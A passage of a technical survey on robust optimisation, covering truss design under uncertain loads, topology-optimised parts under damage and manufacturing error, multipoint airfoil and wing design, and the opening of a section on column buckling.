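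Designing for several loads instead of one can change the result. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski designed towers shaped like truncated pyramids, with three, four or five sides, to carry forces that twist the top. In one version all the forces act together as a single load, and in the other each force is a separate load case. The table gives compliances relative to the ordinary optimum under its own design loads, with stray loads of up to 30 per cent.

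| Sides | Load cases | Ordinary design, worst case | Robust design, design loads | Robust design, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 67.8 | 1.003 | 1.003 |
| 4 | 1 | 109.9 | 1.003 | 1.003 |
| 5 | 1 | 24.6 | 1.002 | 1.002 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.27 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 4 | 37.7 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.69 | 1.56 | 1.56 |

With a single load case, making the design robust raises compliance under the design load by at most 0.3 per cent, which Ben-Tal and Nemirovski called "almost costless". With several load cases, the increases are 9, 29 and 56 per cent. Robustness helps the four-sided tower considerably, cutting its worst-case compliance from 37.7 to 1.29. In the five-sided tower, it raises compliance under the design loads by 56 per cent and improves the worst case by only 8 per cent, which few engineers would accept. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski found it hard to say which kind of design was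 better here. As a compromise, they suggested accepting a worst case up to, say, 10 per cent above the best achievable, then minimising compliance under the design loads within that limit.

Part of this penalty comes from the shape of the uncertainty set, which contains combinations of the design loads as well as stray loads. For the ordinary three-sided tower with three load cases, the worst-case compliance is 1.27 whether stray loads can reach 10 or 30 per cent, so the worst load is probably a combination of the design loads. If those forces can never act together, the designer is accepting a penalty to guard against a load that cannot occur.

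The order of the calculations also affects how much stiffness a robust design gives up. For the cantilever, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski first found the ordinary optimum and then strengthened it using only the joints it already had. Yonekura and Kanno showed that this shortcut can miss the best robust design. On their 51-bar problem it gave a worst-case compliance of 6.32 kN·cm, while a full search found a truss with one more free joint and a worst-case compliance of 6.06 kN·cm. Across their three problems, the best robust trusses had worst-case compliances 3 to 4 per cent above those of the unstable trusses under the design load alone. The full search took about four hours for the 67-bar truss, compared with four seconds for the ordinary optimum.

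On paper, the robust antenna has a much higher sidelobe level than the ordinary optimum, at 0.065 with the ellipsoidal margin and 0.110 with the interval margin, against 0.018. However, obtaining 0.018 would require weights accurate to far better than 0.1 per cent, so the ordinary optimum's advantage is largely theoretical. The ellipsoidal design keeps its sidelobe level below 0.066 with errors of 0.1 per cent. Even with errors of 2 per cent, twenty times larger than it was designed for, the level stays below 0.072 and the main beam leaves its permitted range by at most 0.009.

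Ben-Tal and colleagues found that protecting the NETLIB problems against errors of 0.1 per cent worsened the objective by less than 1 per cent in every case. Protecting against larger errors worsened it more. Bertsimas and Sim allowed errors of 2 per cent in PILOT4 and found that full protection worsened the objective by 7.11 per cent.

### Adjustable protection

Bertsimas and Sim also proposed a simpler way to avoid protecting against every error at once. The designer chooses a number Γ for each constraint, and the solution must remain valid when any Γ of that constraint's uncertain coefficients take their worst values. The margin is the sum of the Γ largest values of δⱼ|xⱼ|. Setting Γ to zero gives the ordinary problem, and setting it to the number of uncertain coefficients gives Soyster's full protection. The robust problem is still a linear program, and the method also works when some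 variables must be whole numbers.

If more than Γ coefficients change, the constraint may still hold, because some errors are likely to offset others. For n independent errors with symmetric distributions, the chance of breaking the constraint is roughly the chance that a normally distributed quantity exceeds its mean by (Γ − 1)/√n standard deviations. To keep the chance of a violation below 1 per cent, the designer needs a Γ of about 34 for a constraint with 200 uncertain coefficients, or 17 per cent of them. With 2,000 coefficients, Γ must be 105, or about 5 per cent of them. With only five coefficients, the designer has to protect against errors in all of them.

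Bertsimas and Sim tested the method on a problem of choosing the most valuable cargo within a weight limit from 200 items, whose weights could each be wrong by 10 per cent. Full protection reduced the value of the cargo by 5.5 per cent. A Γ of 36.8 reduced it by 1.54 per cent and kept the chance of overloading below 0.6 per cent. In PILOT4, by contrast, cutting the chance of breaking a constraint to about 0.1 per cent worsened the optimal value by 7.05 per cent, nearly as much as full protection did, because no constraint in that problem has more than 29 uncertain coefficients.

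### Errors outside the uncertainty set

A robust counterpart's guarantee covers only data inside its uncertainty set, which may leave out loads a designer expects it to include. The ellipsoid for the six-joint truss contains the full design load and every stray load up to a tenth of that size, but not both at full strength together. Such a combination can lie outside the ellipsoid by a factor of √2. Because compliance grows with the square of the load, the guaranteed limit is then twice 17.400, or 34.8.

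Designers can guard against errors outside the uncertainty set by enlarging it. Ben-Tal and colleagues compare this with making the bars of a railway bridge 30 to 50 per cent thicker than calculated, to allow for inaccurate models and rare conditions. They also describe a version of the robust counterpart that limits how quickly constraint violations may grow as the data move further outside the set. A larger set may require a different structure as well as more material. As Yonekura and Kanno increased the stray loads on their 22-bar truss, the best design changed layout, taking four different forms in all, with fewer but thicker bars at higher levels of uncertainty.

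The calculations for these trusses cover compliance but not stress or buckling, and a larger uncertainty set would not change that. In the three-sided tower under a single load, the horizontal bars that provide stability contain about 0.1 per cent of the material. Checking whether such thin bars would buckle requires a separate calculation.

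## Topology-optimised parts under changed loads, damage and manufacturing error

Commercial topology optimisation programs usually start from a solid block, instead of a list of possible bars, and select which parts of it to keep. The results often look like trusses, and they too contain only the material needed to carry the design load. Researchers have calculated how such parts perform when the load changes direction, when a member breaks, and when a machine cuts every member slightly too thin. They have also found designs that looked good only because of a flaw in the computer model.

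### How the density method works

The standard method divides the block into a grid of small cells, called finite elements, and gives each a density between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). It then works as follows:

1. The program spreads the permitted material evenly. If the budget is half the block's volume, every element starts with a density of 0.5.
2. It converts each density ρ into a stiffness, E = [ε + (1 − ε)ρᵖ]E₀. Here E₀ is the stiffness of the solid material, ε is a tiny number such as 10⁻⁶ that keeps empty elements from having no stiffness at all, and p is a penalty.
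3. It calculates how the whole grid deforms under the load, which gives the compliance.
4. It calculates how much the compliance would change if each density changed slightly.
5. It moves material to the elements where it helps most, keeps the total within the budget and returns to step 2.

The penalty discourages intermediate densities, which most factories cannot make. With p = 3, an element of density 0.5 uses half as much material as a solid one but has an eighth of the stiffness. By the last iteration, most densities are close to 0 or 1, so most design variables are at or near one of their bounds.

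### Loads from another direction

Feng, Zhang and Khandelwal (2025), in *Finite Strain Robust Topology Optimization Considering Multiple Uncertainties*, optimised a soft block that carries a downward load of 0.08 N. They used a grid of 25,600 elements and about 800 iterations, and their calculation allowed for large deformations, which most such studies ignore. They made one ordinary design and three robust ones. For the robust designs, the load varied at random with a standard deviation of about 1, 4 or 12.5 per cent of its mean, and the optimiser penalised variation in compliance.

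When the researchers added a small sideways force, the ordinary design deformed far more than any robust design. The robust design for the most variable load deformed least. (The paper gives the sideways force as 0.01 N in one place and 0.001 N in another, so it was either an eighth or an eightieth of the main load.) The robust designs were less stiff than the ordinary one under the intended load.

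Some companies already guard against such loads by hand. In *On Robustness Criteria and Robust Topology Optimization with Uncertain Loads*, Kočvara (2013) quotes an industrial engineer whose team always considers the nominal loads tilted by up to 30 degrees as well as the original loads. Kočvara automated this practice with an algorithm that finds the most harmful small change to each load, adds the changed load as a new load case, and optimises again. The algorithm is easier to run on large problems than the full robust counterpart.

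Kočvara measures a design's vulnerability by dividing its compliance under the most harmful load by its compliance under the nominal one. In the simplest example, optimising for a horizontal load produces a single horizontal bar, whose vulnerability is practically infinite. Adding one load case reduces the vulnerability to 2.25, and adding another makes the design robust, by a criterion that allows compliance to rise by at most 5 per cent. The algorithm changes loads only at points where the specification already places one, so it does not protect against loads applied elsewhere.

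Protecting a part against one kind of variation also leaves it exposed to others. Feng and colleagues made another design that allowed for variation in load, material stiffness and member thickness together. Designs that allowed for only one of these were more sensitive to the other two. Some variation is hard to design out. When stiffness varied in the same way on both sides of the block, the robust designs were as sensitive as the ordinary one. They did better only when one side became softer than the other, which makes the block lean.

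All these results concern compliance. Lelièvre, Beaurepaire and colleagues (2016), in *On the consideration of uncertainty in design*, call a design robust if its performance varies little and reliable if it rarely breaks a constraint. A block with steady compliance is robust in this sense but may still exceed a stress limit.

### Loss of a member

European certification rules for large aircraft require a fail-safe structure to carry its designated loads after one load path, such as a strut, has failed. Ambrozkiewicz (2022), in *Structural optimization of components and joints in assemblies considering fail-safety*, a thesis from Hamburg University of Technology, tested optimised parts against this idea by removing one strut or joint at a time. The first part was a flat cantilever attached to a wall at only two places. Removing the material near one of them raised its compliance from 214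 to 12,308, so the loaded point would move 58 times as far. As with the cantilever truss, the figure mainly shows that almost no stiffness remained.

An L-shaped bracket did even worse, going from 101 to 28,989. Most of its struts met at the inner corner, and the worst damage removed that joint.

Ambrozkiewicz improved the cantilever in two ways, by reshaping the members so that the worst damage did less harm and by starting from a redundant layout. Limiting the amount of material in every small neighbourhood creates this redundancy, because it forces the optimiser to replace a thick strut with several thin ones.

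| Cantilever design | Material (% of block) | Compliance, intact | Compliance, worst damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.0 | 214 | 12,308 |
| Original, reshaped | 40.0 | 230 | 7,364 |
| Redundant | 37.2 | 328 | 1,146 |
| Redundant, reshaped | 37.2 | 316 | 577 |

Reshaping alone raised nominal compliance by 8 per cent, and the part would still be useless after damage. The reshaped redundant design is 48 per cent more compliant than the original when intact, partly because it contains 7 per cent less material, but the worst damage does not quite double its compliance. Finding such designs took at most 5.6 times as many analyses as an ordinary optimisation.

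An older approach removes square patches of material from fixed positions and optimises for the worst case. In the same university's *Stress-Based Topology Optimization Considering Uncertainties or Partial Damage*, Kranz (2025) used it to minimise stress, then tested the finished designs by cutting their actual struts and joints. The worst cut raised the highest stress 10.5-fold in a cantilever designed with patches 20 elements wide, but only 1.8-fold in one designed with patches 30 elements wide.

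The optimiser also tended to place joints where the corners of several patches met, because no single patch could completely remove a joint there. The patches are meant to represent the loss of a joint, but such a design is safer against the listed patches than against that loss.

Testing more patches made the design worse. The highest stress after the worst cut was 1.39 in the study's units with 60 patches that covered the cantilever without overlapping, and 2.65 with a patch at every possible position, 6,860 in all. Kranz attributes this to patches near the edge, which left only a few elements to carry the load. The resulting stresses dominated the optimisation, and the second load path became thin and in places disappeared.

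If damage is applied to the actual members instead of at fixed positions, the design may never settle while the layout is still changing, because each new strut is damaged, shrinks and is replaced by another. Ambrozkiewicz therefore fixed the layout first and considered damage only while reshaping it. The damaged areas also had to be larger than the members, or the optimiser could route material around the damage.

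In another of Kranz's comparisons, a redundant cantilever had 17 per cent more stress when intact than a non-redundant one, but about 80 per cent less after the worst cut. Limiting material in each neighbourhood, without simulating damage, took about 2 hours on one processor, while simulating the damage patches took 12 hours on 16 processors. However, the best cantilever from the first method had 3.9 times the stress after damage.

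Both researchers considered the loss of only one member at a time and excluded the area around the load. Kranz also points out that the cuts tested did not include a crack running from the bracket's inner corner into a nearby hole, although this seemed more realistic than the loss of a whole joint.

### Members made too thin or too thick

Milling or etching can remove too much or too little material along every edge. This error affects thin members most. If a process removes an extra 0.1 mm from each side of a strut 2 mm thick, the strut keeps 90 per cent of its cross-section and 73 per cent of its bending stiffness, which is proportional to the cube of the thickness. A 0.5 mm neck keeps 60 per cent of its cross-section and 22 per cent of its bending stiffness, and a 0.2 mm neck disappears.

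To guard against this, the optimiser can analyse three versions of each design (as drawn, with every member thinner, and with every member thicker) and improve the worst one. The versions are easy to generate because density programs already blur the design slightly, so density falls gradually from 1 to 0 across each edge. A threshold determines where in this blurred strip the solid part ends, and a higher threshold makes every member thinner. Kranz, for example, used thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

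This roughly triples the number of analyses but usually reduces nominal performance only slightly. *Topological design of electromechanical actuators with robustness* (2012) found that the approach also prevents struts and gaps only one element wide.

A manufacturing process can cut too deeply at one end of a part and not deeply enough at the other, and making the part uniformly thinner does not represent this. Schevenels, Lazarov and Sigmund therefore let the threshold vary from place to place in *Robust topology optimization accounting for spatially varying manufacturing errors* (2011). Feng and colleagues did the same with their block and found that the best layout depended on how quickly the error varied across it. Kranz tried a method that needs less computation because it assumes that performance changes in proportion to the error. It worked acceptably for variations in material properties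 but failed for variations in shape.

Designing a part to tolerate manufacturing error does not protect it against the loss of a member. Ambrozkiewicz designed the original cantilever with the three-version method, and its compliance still rose 58-fold when a member was missing.

### Designs that exploit flaws in the model

In the cases above, the calculations were broadly right for the assumed conditions. Some optimised designs perform poorly even under those conditions, because the optimiser has arrived at a design whose performance the model predicts wrongly.

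Early density programs often produced checkerboards, in which solid and empty elements alternate and the solid ones touch only at their corners. A real part could carry almost no force through such contacts. But in the model, two elements that share a corner also share a node, a point at which they must move together, and the node can transmit any force. The simplest elements also cannot bend sharply enough to capture how much the material around a corner would deform. The pattern therefore looks stiff for the amount of material it uses.

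The usual fix for checkerboards is a filter that replaces each element's density with a weighted average of the densities around it, so that neighbouring elements can no longer alternate between solid and empty. As Kranz describes, the filter created grey regions of intermediate density, so researchers added a projection step that pushes densities back towards 0 or 1. A sharp projection makes calculated stresses oscillate between iterations, so some programs limit its sharpness. Checkerboards can also return if a later step cancels the filter's effect. Ambrozkiewicz's reshaping method did this by giving every element its own threshold, so it needed a second round of filtering and projection.

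Single-node hinges have a similar origin. They appear mainly in compliant mechanisms, one-piece devices that move by bending instead of turning on pins. In the model, two solid regions that touch at one node can rotate freely and still pass force to each other, which is ideal for a mechanism. A real hinge of zero width would fall apart, and a wider one would resist turning. Filtering alone did not reliably remove these hinges. The three-version method does, because the hinge breaks in the thin version and stiffens in the thick one, so it no longer improves the worst case.

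A third flaw is that a truss can meet every bar's buckling limit and still be unstable as a whole. Ming Zhou, a structural engineer, pointed this out in 1996, and Rozvany worked through a small example in *Difficulties in truss topology optimization with stress, local buckling and system stability constraints*. Two vertical steel bars, each 3 m long, stand end to end and carry 200 kN. A horizontal brace holds the joint between them in place. The brace carries no force while the bars are perfectly straight, so the optimiser removes it. Each bar is still thick enough not to buckle on its own, but the joint can now move sideways.

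Rozvany's first repair required the whole truss to be stable. The optimiser then restored the 12 m brace with a cross-section of 7.62 mm², equivalent to a square rod less than 3 mm across. A brace this thin would buckle as soon as the joint pushed on it. The buckling limit on the brace itself had no effect, because the calculated force in the brace was still zero.

The second repair was to assume that the joint starts 30 mm out of line, so that the brace carries a force from the beginning. The required cross-section of a 20 m brace rose to 3,050 mm², and the truss needed 80.4 litres of steel. A single 6 m column with no joint needs only 38.7 litres, but the optimiser could not find this design because the list of permitted bars included the joint.

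That penalty depends heavily on the length of the brace. With the 12 m brace of the first repair, the same formulas give about 41.3 litres, only 7 per cent more than the single column. Rozvany called the results preliminary and expected tubes to do better than the solid square bars in the example. Optimised plates can have the same difficulty as trusses, because they also develop slender struts in compression.

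Including random variation in the optimisation can expose some of this instability without a separate stability constraint. Feng and colleagues found that ordinary optimisation could produce unstable designs, but adding variations that break the part's symmetry favoured stable ones.

### A test on wooden beams

Feng and colleagues, Ambrozkiewicz, Kranz and Rozvany checked their designs only by calculation, and physical tests of robust topology optimisation are rare. *Scalable gradient-based approaches for topology and shape optimization under uncertainty* (Krüger, 2026), another Hamburg thesis, is one exception. Krüger measured how stiffness and grain direction varied in sheets of wood, then optimised a small beam with and without allowing for that variation. The beam was supported near its ends and loaded in the middle. One beam of each design was laser-cut from each of 24 sheets.

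| Compliance (N·mm) | Ordinary design | Robust design |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted mean | 87.4 | 87.0 |
| Measured mean | 93.8 | 89.2 |
| Predicted standard deviation | 9.5 | 9.3 |
| Measured standard deviation | 14.6 | 9.6 |

In the calculation, the robust design was slightly stiffer even under nominal conditions, because the search happened to reach a better solution. Its measured variation was 34 per cent lower, compared with a predicted reduction of about 2 per cent. Krüger suggests that the small sample, experimental error or variation missing from the model could explain the gap. The test therefore supports the robust design but does not confirm the predicted size of its advantage.

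Krüger designed both beams for a load of 100 N, but the tested beams began to buckle sideways at about 80 N, and their stiffness dropped sharply. The compliances in the table are extrapolated from measurements between 15 and 40 N. The robust calculation allowed for slight warping of the sheets, but its linear equations could not represent buckling.

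## Airfoils and wings tuned to chosen flight conditions

A wing has to work over a continuous range of speeds and weights, but in practice an optimiser can calculate its drag at only a few of them. Each sampled flight condition is the equivalent of a load case for a bracket. An optimiser with enough freedom shapes the surface to suit the sampled conditions, and drag often rises between them. Engineers have tried to prevent this by sampling more conditions, averaging over a range of speeds, restraining the search and adding missing constraints.

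An airfoil is the cross-section of a wing. Engineers describe its performance with lift and drag coefficients, which are those forces scaled for wing area, speed and air density. An aircraft needs a higher lift coefficient when it flies more slowly or carries more weight, so an airfoil with low drag at only one lift coefficient has little use.

### A bump for every sampled condition

Mark Drela, an aerodynamicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, designed the DAE-11 airfoil by traditional methods in 1987 for Daedalus, a human-powered aircraft. In *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization* (1998), he tried to improve it with an optimiser. Its variables were the heights of sine waves added to the airfoil's surface, so more variables allowed finer detail.

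With 40 variables and only the lift coefficient fixed, the optimiser produced an airfoil too thin to exist physically. After several attempts, Drela arrived at a workable set of constraints, which fixed the thickness at two places, the angles of the leading and trailing edges, and the pitching moment (the airfoil's tendency to rotate nose-down). Without the last constraint, the optimiser would have worsened the pitching moment and made the wing heavier.

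At a lift coefficient of 1.25, the optimiser then reduced the drag coefficient from about 0.0099 to 0.0084, or 16 per cent. (Drela's text gives 13 per cent, which does not match its own figures.) As the number of free variables rose from 5 to 40, drag at that point kept falling, but the range of lift coefficients with reduced drag shrank almost to nothing.

The cause was a small bump on the surface. At the low speeds of human-powered flight, smooth air near the surface separates from it, becomes turbulent and reattaches, leaving a bubble of slow air underneath, where mixing causes drag. The bump filled the bubble and let the flow reattach with little mixing. But the bubble moves when the lift coefficient changes. At lower lift, the air separated from the bump itself and formed an even larger bubble. At higher lift, the air became turbulent well ahead of the bump, which increased friction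 and soon led to a stall.

Drela repeated the optimisation with two and then six lift coefficients, giving more weight to the higher ones.

| Lift coefficients sampled | Shape variables | Bumps | Result compared with the original airfoil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 40 | 1 | Better only very close to 1.25 |
| 1.0, 1.5 | 60 | 2 | Worse in practice, with extra drag between the two points |
| 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 | 90 | 6 | Slightly better at lower lift, with small ripples in drag |

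Adding conditions produced more bumps, though each did less harm. Drela expected much denser sampling to merge them into a smooth surface, but did not run that case. The six-condition airfoil also had a strongly curved trailing edge and a hollow in its upper surface, which would be hard to build with the light structures used in human-powered aircraft. Preventing these features would have required more constraints and another optimisation.

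### Thickness constraints and shock waves

Drela's other test case was the RAE 2822, an airfoil for speeds near that of sound. At Mach 0.74, or 74% of the speed of sound, air accelerates past the speed of sound over the top of this airfoil, then slows abruptly at a shock wave, which adds drag.

The optimiser first had to preserve the airfoil's thickness at one point, 35 per cent of the way back from the leading edge. It did so and reduced drag by 40 per cent, but made the airfoil considerably thinner on average across the spar box, the part of the wing that resists bending. Drela replaced the constraint with a limit on the average bending strain in the box. The next optimum had a reasonable thickness across the box but a deep hollow in the underside just in front of it, where the strain limit had no effect. The hollow improved the distribution of lift but might not have been practical to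 build.

This airfoil still had 37 per cent less drag than the original, so forbidding the thin spar box reduced the saving by only 3 percentage points. The optimiser switched to another shape that the designer had not intended. AI safety researchers call such a substitute the "nearest unblocked strategy".

The new airfoil also had no shock wave at Mach 0.74. A slight bump near the middle of the upper surface slowed the air gradually. At lower Mach numbers, the flattened surface ahead of the bump produced a strong shock and considerably more drag than the original airfoil had. Drag also rose rapidly above Mach 0.74.

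In 1977, Hicks and Vanderplaats found that minimising an airfoil's drag at Mach 0.75 increased it at Mach 0.70, a result that Padula and Li reproduce in *Options for Robust Airfoil Optimization Under Uncertainty*. A theorem by the mathematician Cathleen Morawetz gives a reason to expect this. In air without friction, an airfoil with shock-free flow at one speed near that of sound develops a shock if the speed changes slightly. *Objective Function and Constraints for Robust Transonic Aerofoil Optimization* (Poole, Allen and Rendall, 2017) notes that NASA's designers accepted a weak shock at the design speed because this reduced the penalty at other speeds.

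Optimizing the RAE 2822 at Mach 0.68 as well as 0.74 produced two bumps, one at each shock position, and no improvement above Mach 0.74. Optimizing it at four Mach numbers, from 0.68 to 0.76, produced four bumps, much milder than those on the DAE-11. Drela considered this airfoil an attractive improvement over the original, apart from the hollow underside, a thin trailing edge and a worse pitching moment. It also reached a higher speed than the original before drag began to rise steeply.

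### How many conditions are enough

Drela suggested that the number of sampled conditions must grow in proportion to the number of shape variables. In *Robust Airfoil Optimization to Achieve Consistent Drag Reduction Over a Mach Range*, Li, Huyse and Padula (2001) proved more precisely that an airfoil with m free variables needs at least m + 1 sampled conditions to avoid being tuned to them.

When an optimiser minimises a weighted sum of the drag at r Mach numbers, the weighted gradients of these drags with respect to the m shape variables add up to zero at the optimum. The gradients therefore span at most r − 1 dimensions. If r is no larger than m, at least one direction of shape change is perpendicular to every gradient.

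A small step of size t in that direction changes drag at the sampled Mach numbers only in proportion to t². At some other Mach number, where the slope in that direction is not zero, drag changes in proportion to t, and the designer can choose the sign of the step that reduces it. If t is 0.01, the drag increase at the sampled Mach numbers is of the order of 0.0001, and the reduction at the other Mach number is of the order of 0.01. The optimiser therefore misses a worthwhile improvement between the sampled conditions that would add negligible drag at them.

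Changing the weights does not help, because the argument holds for any positive weights. But the argument does not establish how much drag increases between the chosen conditions, and the increase may be small. Meeting the requirement also takes a lot of computation, because an airfoil with 100 free variables would need 101 flow calculations for every shape the optimiser tries.

### Averaging over a range of speeds

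A designer can minimise the average drag over a range of speeds, weighted by how often the aircraft flies at each speed. In practice, a computer estimates this average as a weighted sum of the drag at a few Mach numbers. The optimiser can then lower the estimate more than the true average by creating a dip in drag at each of these Mach numbers. Huyse and Lewis therefore proposed shifting the sampled Mach numbers at random before each optimisation step, so that a dip at any fixed speed would bring no lasting benefit.

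Li and colleagues kept the speeds fixed but restrained the search. Their profile method works as follows:

1. It calculates the drag, and its slopes, at each sampled Mach number.
2. It looks for a shape change that should reduce drag by the same percentage, such as 5 per cent, at all of them.
3. Of the changes that would achieve this, it makes the smallest.
4. It repeats these steps until it can find no further useful reduction.

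A change that lowers drag at one speed by raising it at another fails the second step. The third step keeps the airfoil close to its starting shape and discourages small bumps.

The test case for the method was the NACA 0012, a symmetrical airfoil, with 20 shape variables and four Mach numbers between 0.7 and 0.8. The airfoils stayed smooth and had no dips in drag at the sampled Mach numbers. Using three or eight Mach numbers instead of four made little difference. The table compares the three approaches, with drag calculated at 24 Mach numbers across the range.

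| Method, with four Mach numbers | Smallest drag reduction | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, fixed speeds | 46.2% | 81.1% | 89.4% |
| Weighted average, randomly shifted speeds | 49.6% | 82.6% | 89.4% |
| Profile method, fixed speeds | 1.4% | 69.7% | 82.7% |

The ordinary weighted sum produced dips in drag at its four speeds, as the theorem predicts. Yet its drag was lower than the profile method's across the range, even between the dips. The profile method removed the dips but stopped at a worse airfoil, because no small change would reduce drag at every sampled speed at once. Randomly shifting the speeds avoided the dips and gave the lowest average drag.

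These results probably make all three methods look better than they are. The NACA 0012 is a poor airfoil at such speeds, so it had a lot of drag to remove, whereas Drela began with airfoils that experts had already refined. The calculations also ignored friction, so they could not reproduce the separation bubbles that the DAE-11's bumps exploited.

With the ordinary method, the dips in the drag curve appeared only after step 25 of about 32. This suggests that a designer can avoid much of the tuning by stopping early. Padula and Li found something similar when they limited the size of each step and always chose the smallest suitable shape change. After 50 steps with four fixed Mach numbers, drag across the range was very close to the result of using 21 Mach numbers, the minimum the theorem requires for 20 variables. Each step with four Mach numbers needed about a fifth as much computation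 as a step with 21.

### Changing the objective

Poole and colleagues tried to make the optimisation objective more like an airline's. They first minimised the drag of a NACA 0012 at Mach 0.75, then at Mach 0.73 and 0.75 together. Both designs had over 90 per cent less drag in calculations that again ignored friction, but they performed poorly at other speeds and loads.

They then maximised range, which rises with speed and with the lift-to-drag ratio, and let the optimiser vary the Mach number. When they counted only drag from the shock, the optimiser again found shock-free airfoils. When they added induced drag, which a wing of finite span incurs by producing lift, the optimal speeds were higher and the airfoils had a shock. The resulting airfoils had less drag than the original at every Mach number tested.

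The outcome depended on the size of the added term. The term worked reliably for a wing with an aspect ratio (its span relative to its width) of about 3, but generally not for a wing with a ratio of about 21. Airliner wings have a ratio closer to 9, which the researchers did not test.

### Buffet as a missing constraint

Buffet is shaking caused by separated flow. On an airliner, it begins when a shock wave on the wing becomes strong enough to separate the flow behind it. European rules require a 30 per cent margin between cruise lift and the lift at which buffet begins, so that the aircraft can turn or fly through turbulence safely. This margin limits how high an aircraft of a given weight can fly.

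Kenway and Martins (2017), in *Buffet-Onset Constraint Formulation for Aerodynamic Shape Optimization*, optimised the wing of the Common Research Model, a public design for a long-range airliner, without a buffet constraint. They used 216 variables for the wing's shape and 9 for its twist, and did not let the wing become thinner anywhere. Optimising for a single cruise condition reduced drag by 3.4 per cent, but the new wing was most efficient at a lift coefficient that an airline could not use, because it left too little margin before buffet. Over the conditions in which the aircraft could normally cruise, it was on average 4.6 per cent less efficient than the original.

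Lyu, Kenway and Martins had earlier reduced the drag of the same aircraft's wing by 8.5 per cent at one flight condition. The resulting wing had a sharp leading edge, which made the flow prone to separate at other conditions. Optimising for several conditions produced a more robust wing.

Kenway and Martins first tried adding two conditions near the onset of buffet to the drag objective. With equal weights on all three conditions, buffet began much later, but drag in normal cruise was higher than the original design's. Giving cruise two-thirds of the weight worked better, but the same weights might not suit another aircraft.

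Kenway and Martins then made buffet a constraint. A common test estimates its onset from the point where the graph of lift against wing angle bends away from a straight line. They rejected this test partly because an optimiser could alter its result by changing the graph at low lift. Their own constraint measures the area of the wing over which air flows backwards and limits it to 4 per cent of the aircraft's reference area. This limit agreed well with wind-tunnel measurements for the original aircraft, but they checked the optimised wings only by calculation.

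The table uses their measure of efficiency, the Mach number times the lift-to-drag ratio. The last column gives the average change over the conditions in which each aircraft could normally cruise with the required margin.

| Conditions in the drag objective | Buffet constraint | Peak efficiency | Change in usable efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wing | – | 17.13 | – |
| 1 cruise | No | 17.73 | −4.6% |
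| 1 cruise | Yes | 17.67 | −0.1% |
| 1 cruise, 2 near buffet, equal weights | No | 17.18 | −0.5% |
| 1 cruise, 2 near buffet, cruise weighted | No | 17.31 | +1.1% |
| 5 cruise | No | 17.35 | +0.6% |
| 5 cruise | Yes | 17.40 | +2.0% |

The constraint lowered the single-condition wing's peak efficiency by only 0.3 per cent and removed nearly all of the loss in normal use. Most of the wing's best performance still lay outside the usual cruising conditions, so the constraint alone did not make it a good wing. With five cruise conditions, the constraint reduced efficiency by about 0.2 per cent over the original aircraft's cruising range, but let the aircraft fly higher, where it was more efficient. An aircraft whose engines are too weak to reach that height would not gain the full 2 per cent.

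### Work in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still often optimise for a single condition when they compare algorithms. In *Derivative-free optimization is competitive for aerodynamic design optimization in moderate dimensions*, Plaban, Bachman and Renganathan (2025) used one fixed Mach number for each of their three shapes, including the RAE 2822. This is reasonable for testing how quickly an algorithm finds a minimum, but lower drag in such a test does not mean the wing is better.

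Other recent methods search for bad conditions instead of fixing them beforehand. Kurt, Bük and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Airfoil Design Optimization via a Bilevel Model-Based Methodology*, maximise the RAE 2822's worst lift-to-drag ratio over a range of speeds and wing angles. For each new shape, the program builds a statistical model from a few flow calculations and uses it to look for the worst combination. A bump that helps at only one speed therefore does not improve the score. The search is approximate, so it could miss a narrow range of high drag. The researchers monitored the aircraft's pitching-moment requirement separately and did not impose it as a constraint.

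Weights are still hard to choose when a design has several objectives. *Multiobjective Aerodynamic Design Optimization of the NASA Common Research Model* (2025) keeps the objectives separate and looks for a set of designs in which none can improve on one objective without doing worse on another. The designer can see the trade-offs between these designs before choosing one.

Machine-learning models have greatly reduced the computation needed to sample many conditions. In *Uncertainty-Aware Data-Based Method for Fast and Reliable Shape Optimization* (2026), a trained model replaces the flow calculations, so adding conditions takes little extra computation. But an optimiser can exploit errors in the trained model, much as structural optimisers once exploited checkerboard patterns, so the method accounts for the model's uncertainty.

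*ShapeBench* (Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 103 aerodynamic design tasks, gives an example of such errors. The researchers used several optimisers, including some that use large language models to propose designs, to minimise a car's drag as predicted by a trained model. All of them found cars with very low predicted drag but visibly unrealistic shapes, with drooping rear ends. The researchers built a program to flag such designs.

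In ShapeBench's airfoil tasks, the trained model's predictions can be compared with those of XFOIL, an established flow program. The model's error was at most 2.67 per cent for the best airfoils optimised over several conditions, and about 9 per cent for the best airfoil optimised for lift-to-drag ratio at one condition. The difference is partly because dividing lift by drag magnifies errors, but Fazliani and colleagues also note that the model was least reliable near the edge of its valid range, where some of these designs lay.

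A designer can leave a margin for such errors. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) does this for a glider, but only at three chosen speeds. Its trained model gives a range for each prediction, calibrated to contain the true value 95 per cent of the time. Both ends of the range for lift must be within 5 per cent of the glider's weight, and the stability requirements must hold at the unfavourable end of their ranges.

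## Buckling in optimised columns, panels and shells

An airfoil tuned to one speed has more drag at other speeds, but an optimised column or panel that is slightly bent can collapse suddenly, well below its calculated strength. The cause is buckling. For a perfectly straight column with hinged ends, Euler's formula gives the compressive load at which it suddenly bows sideways as

P = π²EI/L²

where E is the stiffness of the material, L is the column's length, and I grows as the material lies further from the centre of the cross-section. The strength of the material does not appear in the formula, so a slender column of stronger steel buckles at the same load.

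A thin-walled column can buckle into two kinds of shape, called modes. In overall buckling the whole column bows, while in local buckling its walls ripple and its axis stays straight. The ideal buckling load is the load at which a perfect structure would buckle. Real structures have imperfections, small departures from their intended shape, and usually buckle at a lower load.

### Why minimum weight makes the two loads equal

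Suppose a designer is making a square aluminium tube 2 m long with a cross-sectional area of 400 mm², and can choose only its width. A wider tube has thinner walls. The load at which the whole tube bows (overall buckling) is proportional to the square of the width, but the load at which the walls ripple (local buckling) is inversely proportional to its fourth power.

| Width (mm) | Wall thickness (mm) | Overall buckling load (kN) | Local buckling load (kN) |
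|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.67 | 41 | 78 |
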